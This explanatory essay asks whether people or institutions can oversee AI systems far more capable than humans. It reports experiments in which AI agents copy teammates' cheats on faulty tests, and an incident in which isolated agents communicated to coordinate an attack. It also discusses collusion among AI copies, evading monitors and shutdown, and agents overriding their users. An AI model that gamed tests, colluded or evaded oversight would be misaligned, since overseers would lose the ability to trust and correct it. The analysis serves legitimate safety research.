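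In one experiment, cheating spread even though an AI reviewer caught nearly all of it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the team's record cheated themselves. The record nearly always showed that the reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. Vaid suggests that cheating spreads because an accepted cheat looks like permission, and because even a rejected one shows agents a method that passes the test. An overseer could address the second cause by hiding rejected work from agents as well as marking it down.

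Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after it first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by posting warnings, much as citizens do when they report problems at a government agency. In these networks, warnings reduced the cheating rate after three rounds from 30% to 12%. In smaller teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after a second. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite the warning. An overseer who mistakenly approves bad work therefore also makes honest agents' warnings less effective.

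Some results are more reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task. The habit also didn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often such cheating happens in ordinary use.

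These agents copied each other, but they weren't conspiring against an overseer. A real incident in the summer of 2026 came closer to that. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how OpenAI agents had coordinated an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, according to METR (2026). A developer that relies on questioning AI systems separately therefore has to keep checking that they are isolated, even if it set them up that way.

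## Does the human record tell us anything about AI far above every human?

Nobody has yet tested oversight on an AI system far more capable than every human at nearly everything, so people who argue about such systems rely heavily on older examples. Optimists point to employers who manage employees smarter than they are and to societies that live with giant corporations. Pessimists reply that in all these examples, humans oversee other humans.

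### Do abler agents do more harm?

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, described a scenario in which AI systems become very good at hitting targets that are easy to measure, such as profits or the number of complaints to the police, and people gradually lose control over where society is heading. The economist Robin Hanson responded using research on agents, the economic term for people who act on someone else's behalf. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he objected that he knew of nothing in that research to support a failure on this scale.

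Agents can earn an agency rent, which is pay beyond the minimum that would get the work done, because the principal can't see everything they know and do. Suppose a good harvest is worth $100,000 more to a farm's owner than a bad one. The harvest is good 80% of the time if the manager works hard and 50% if she doesn't, and hard work costs her the equivalent of $6,000. The owner can't watch her, so he offers a bonus for a good harvest. Hard work raises her chance of getting the bonus by 30 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $20,000 to make the effort worthwhile. She then earns $16,000 on average, of which $10,000 is rent, and the owner still gains an average of $14,000 from her effort after paying her.

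If a more capable manager can raise the chance of a good harvest to 90%, a bonus of $15,000 is enough. Her rent falls to $7,500, and the owner gains $26,500. Models like this one usually assume that everyone reasons perfectly, so in Hanson's view they already cover infinitely smart agents, and they typically predict modest rents. He listed things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results, and agents who are hard to replace or who coordinate easily, but intelligence wasn't on the list. He suspected that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing someone to run the kingdom would do better with a more capable adviser.

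But a principal who reasons perfectly isn't a weak overseer. The farm's owner knows every action the manager could take and how it would affect the harvest. Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers on principals and agents when Hanson wrote, but an extensive search found only two in which the principal reasons less well than the agent.

Suppose the manager can also forge the deed and sell the land. The bonus the owner offers won't prevent this if the owner hasn't thought of it, and the economist's model won't include it if the economist hasn't either. Much of the worry about superhuman AI concerns actions like this that the overseer never considered.

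A small change in the models' assumptions can also change the results completely. For example, if the first manager can pay $10,000 upfront for the job, the owner recovers that manager's entire rent. So we can't use these models to say in general how much AI agents would take. Christiano's scenario doesn't need unusually large rents anyway. AI systems could earn ordinary rents for years, save them, and eventually have more influence than people.

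In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong answered the example of the young monarch with real child kings who were deposed. Edward V of England was twelve when his uncle and official protector took the throne as Richard III, and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. Economists mostly study agents who are subject to courts and contracts. Armstrong concluded that Hanson's case depends entirely on whether institutions or rivals can stop AI systems from abusing their position.

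He seems right about this, but a list of deposed children is weak evidence about intelligence. A reader commented that it would be more useful to compare how often advisers depose child rulers with how often they depose adult ones. If the rates are similar, a wider gap in judgment may not make betrayal more likely. Armstrong mentions that many adult emperors and tsars lost their thrones this way. Richard also had soldiers and a claim to the throne, which presumably mattered more than being cleverer than his nephew.

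### Are corporations a fair comparison?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) replaced "superhuman AI" with "corporation" in the usual argument for an AI catastrophe. Corporations pursue goals, their goals don't match humanity's, and they can do things that no single person can. By the same reasoning, we would expect them to take control of the future. Yet people mostly keep the trouble corporations cause within bounds.

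Grace accepts that corporations may be safer than AI, for example because they are made of people or aren't coherent enough to be dangerous. But then the argument that AI is dangerous has to depend on those differences, and its defenders should state them.

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that a corporation is far better than an individual mainly at work it can divide. Boeing can design a better airliner than any one of its engineers could, but in 2010 a company the size of Microsoft would probably have played Go little better than the best player on its staff.

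Adding people doesn't make anyone think faster, either. Suppose a problem takes one person 100 hours, and 90 of those hours can be split among helpers. A thousand people would still need just over ten hours. An AI system that thinks 50 times as fast as a person would finish alone in two hours.

Corporations also make mistakes that outsiders can see. One person can often think of a better strategy than the one a large company is following. This may be the most important difference for an overseer, because people can still judge much of what a corporation does. A chess player usually can't judge a modern program's moves this way.

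The people inside a company can also restrain it. Executives who had a rival's boss murdered would risk prison, while the company would get much of the benefit. Employees can refuse orders or talk to prosecutors, as Bankman-Fried's colleagues did. A reader commenting on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, a forum copy of Grace's essay, adds that employees' interests conflict more as a corporation grows. Identical copies of an AI system might not have such conflicts.

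These differences may not be permanent. Another reader, commenting under AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*, sees no reason why a clever enough organisation of human-level minds couldn't think faster or more deeply than its members. No company seems to have done this yet.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* argues instead that Grace picked the wrong organisations. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times, and some have brought disaster on their own people. They may also be the reason corporations behave. No government would let a company keep its own nuclear weapons, for example. If so, the record of corporations partly reflects control by something more powerful, which would be missing for an AI system more powerful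 than governments. Still, even the most powerful governments have never ruled everyone.

Grace's comparison shows that something can be more capable than individual people and have the wrong goals without being catastrophic. But corporations stay in check largely because they consist of people and operate among equals. An AI system far more capable than every human would have neither limit.

### Is there a ceiling near human ability?

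If human ability is already close to the maximum in the areas that matter, the capability gap can't grow very large. Kapoor and Narayanan come close to this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue for focusing on power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence, and that people have always gained power through tools. They expect few real tasks to be like chess, where programs far outperform people. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

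Both predictions matter for weak overseers. If AI systems can't persuade much better than a skilled lawyer, the judge of a debate faces only the kind of pressure juries already face. And if nobody can forecast much better than a good human team, the war council can predict nearly as well as the brilliant general it oversees.

Kapoor and Narayanan base this on irreducible error, the error that remains in even the best prediction because the world is partly random. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know, a candidate has a 60% chance of winning. A forecaster who says 60% will have an average squared error of 0.24, and one who says 55% will have 0.2425, so a superhuman forecaster could do almost no better. But if people have overlooked evidence that puts the chance at 90%, a machine that notices it would have an average squared error of 0.09. The dispute is about how often people overlook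 such evidence.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that some error is irreducible but argues that there is no reason to expect the limit to be at the human level. The best person in a village usually loses to the best in a city, who usually loses to the best in the world. Someone writing in 1980 might have thought that no one could forecast better than professional pundits, but researchers later found amateurs who did. The reply concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may be closer to its limit than most things.

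The range of human ability is wide, at least in chess. By Grace's rough figures, about 2,000 Elo points separate the best and worst players, and between 400 and 2,800 separate an amateur from someone who moves at random. Programs took about 40 years to get from amateur level, in the 1950s, to the world champion's level, in 1997. They have kept improving, and now start games against strong players a rook down. This fits a claim that readers discuss under *The Problem*, a statement of the case for AI risk, that once AI systems can compete with professionals at a task, people usually soon can't keep up.

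Grace also doubts that intelligence brings that much power. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and elephants don't rule gnats despite being smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to discount such comparisons in *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It may make no sense to ask whether you or your sister is ahead if each of you is better at one thing, but it does if she is better at two thousand things. They emphasize that AI systems are getting better at an ever wider range of skills. Two people 30 IQ points apart share nearly all their abilities, so their salaries are poor evidence about a system that beats everyone at almost everything.

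The two sides also disagree about what controls can do. Kapoor and Narayanan would rely on audits before release, monitoring afterwards, and standard security rules such as giving a program only the access it needs for its task. In a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan predicted that most future work would be specifying tasks and controlling AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* emphasises that a new capability affects society only through a long causal chain, which should give institutions time to step in.

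AI Futures Project thinks such controls are valuable mainly while AI is near human level, when they can give people time to develop something better. It compares them to ordinary computer security, which stops petty criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence agency. It also expects the chain to be very short inside AI companies, which can use their own newest models for research straight away.

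### What if the overseers are AI systems too?

An overseeing institution can include AI systems as well as people. If those systems are nearly as capable as the one they oversee, the gap that matters is between them and that system, and it may be small even when all of them are far above every human. People would set the rules and make the final decision, much as a court does when it hears expert witnesses.

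This is probably the most promising way to extend the human record. Weapons offer a rough parallel. In the 1530s, 168 Spanish soldiers began the conquest of the Inca empire, and a modern unit could presumably do it with fewer. But one soldier can't seize a modern city, because other soldiers have the same weapons. A coup needs many of them to join without anyone revealing the plan.

A plot among AI systems may be harder to expose if they are copies of one another. Suppose a plot needs 50 AI systems, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 92%. If they are copies that all make the same decision, the chance is 5%. Copies might not need to communicate to coordinate, since each could work out what the others would do. An institution would therefore want overseers from different developers, trained in different ways, with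 something to gain from exposing each other. This would help only partly, because leading models from different companies already make some of the same mistakes. The most capable system may also have no near-equal except its own copies.

People also have to know that the AI overseers are honest, and they can't find out just by asking other AI systems whose honesty is equally uncertain. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a range of approaches, from treating an AI system as a likely enemy to deferring to it completely. It mostly assumes that somebody has separately ensured that the first systems people defer to aren't scheming (secretly working against people), which it describes as a large part of the difficulty. It also assumes that tests of these systems' behaviour aren't misleading. According to the paper, deference is hard to do well in a rush, though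 supervised AI labour might help.

The alternative is to add more human checks, but these may fail together. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and ruled think in roughly comparable ways. Legislators can hold a central bank to account by reading its minutes, questioning its governor and eventually replacing the governor. If the minutes are unhelpful, the other two checks still work. With a superhuman system, every check depends on whether the overseers can evaluate what the system is doing.

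The argument is partly circular, because Rost defines a "radical" gap as one large enough to stop the usual checks from working. Rost doesn't say how large that gap would have to be. Rost also leaves aside the possibility of several AI systems checking each other. AI overseers might make the checks independent again, if their own errors were independent enough.

### Judging a system and being able to stop it

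People who ask whether a group could oversee superhuman AI often conflate whether the group could judge the AI's work with whether it would keep the power to act on its judgment. Armstrong's condition that institutions "detect and punish" abuse includes both.

Suppose an AI system proposes 100 plans. Ninety-five are good and worth $1 million each, and five are bad and would cost $100 million each. Suppose also that overseers with fair judgment catch 90% of the bad plans and wrongly refuse 10% of the good ones. The table shows the average result.

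| | Overseers can refuse a plan | Overseers can't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Fair judgment | gain of $35.5 million | loss of $405 million |
| No judgment | nothing, if they refuse everything | loss of $405 million |

Good judgment is useless here unless overseers can also refuse plans. If they can refuse plans but can't tell good ones from bad, they can prevent disaster by refusing everything, but they give up all the benefits. They may not be willing to do that for long, especially if a rival country or company is accepting its own system's plans. The averages also hide a 41% chance that at least one of the five bad plans gets through. If that plan ends the overseers' power to refuse, they can't stop later plans, however good their judgment is.

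Evidence that people can evaluate a smarter agent's actions or work is often not evidence that they can stop it, and vice versa. Mathematicians could use a proof checker to certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read, but the checker couldn't shut down an AI. Roman senators understood well enough what Caesar was doing, but they couldn't stop him. Conversely, people can stop a model they don't understand by cutting the power to its data centre, as long as the model has no copies elsewhere and people still control the building. Rost considers sanctions the most workable part of accountability, but they work only if the system can't get around them, which a very large capability gap puts in doubt.

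AI overseers mostly help with judgment, and they could weaken human power. If people depend on one AI system to tell them when to intervene and on another to carry out the order, their authority to make the final decision may be only formal. An institution that relies on AI overseers would need a way to stop them that people can operate and test themselves, such as physical control of the computers. It would also need to be able to manage without the systems for a while, or nobody would dare to stop them.

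### What evidence would change people's minds?

Kapoor and Narayanan have said most clearly what would count against their view. AI systems would do so if they forecast elections much better than good human teams or could reliably talk people into harming themselves. According to a forum discussion, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan also said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26.

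In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues discussed a Google demonstration in which a team of AI agents built an operating system for $917. They wrote that it added to growing evidence that agents can work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help. But Google hadn't released the instructions, code or logs, and Kapoor and colleagues want independent evaluators to run such tests.

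The same month, Kapoor and Narayanan argued against "extraordinary" restrictions on AI companies and in favour of resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that no single failure is disastrous. They acknowledged that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and blamed "sclerosis" in the US federal government. But they expect institutions to adapt, so if institutions keep failing to prepare for risks that the two themselves accept, that should also count as evidence against their position.

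In 2025, AI Futures Project expected that AI would start improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years, and that the results would overwhelm ordinary controls. It accepts that these controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed limited in intelligence and had little ability to act on its own. If no such loop had started by 2035, that would be strong evidence against its forecast. Evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view would presumably be that AI systems stopped getting better at new kinds of skill.

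Grace describes what the world might look like if each of her objections is right. In one of these worlds, AI starts out doing a tiny share of the world's thinking and comes to do most of it over several decades, while people get used to dealing with its attempts to gain power. If AI came to do most of the thinking within a few years, that objection would be much weaker.

Hanson's claim that smarter agents aren't more troublesome is also testable. A reader's comment under *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* describes a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson, in which agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shopped online for someone else. Both sometimes overrode that person's wishes, and GPT-4 adjusted less to changes in who knew what. Two old models can't show a trend, but researchers could repeat the test with each new generation, keeping the rules and the overseers the same. If the overseers lost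 more as the agents got smarter, that would count against Hanson's claim. If they didn't, Armstrong could still ask whether the agents would behave as well once nobody could punish them.
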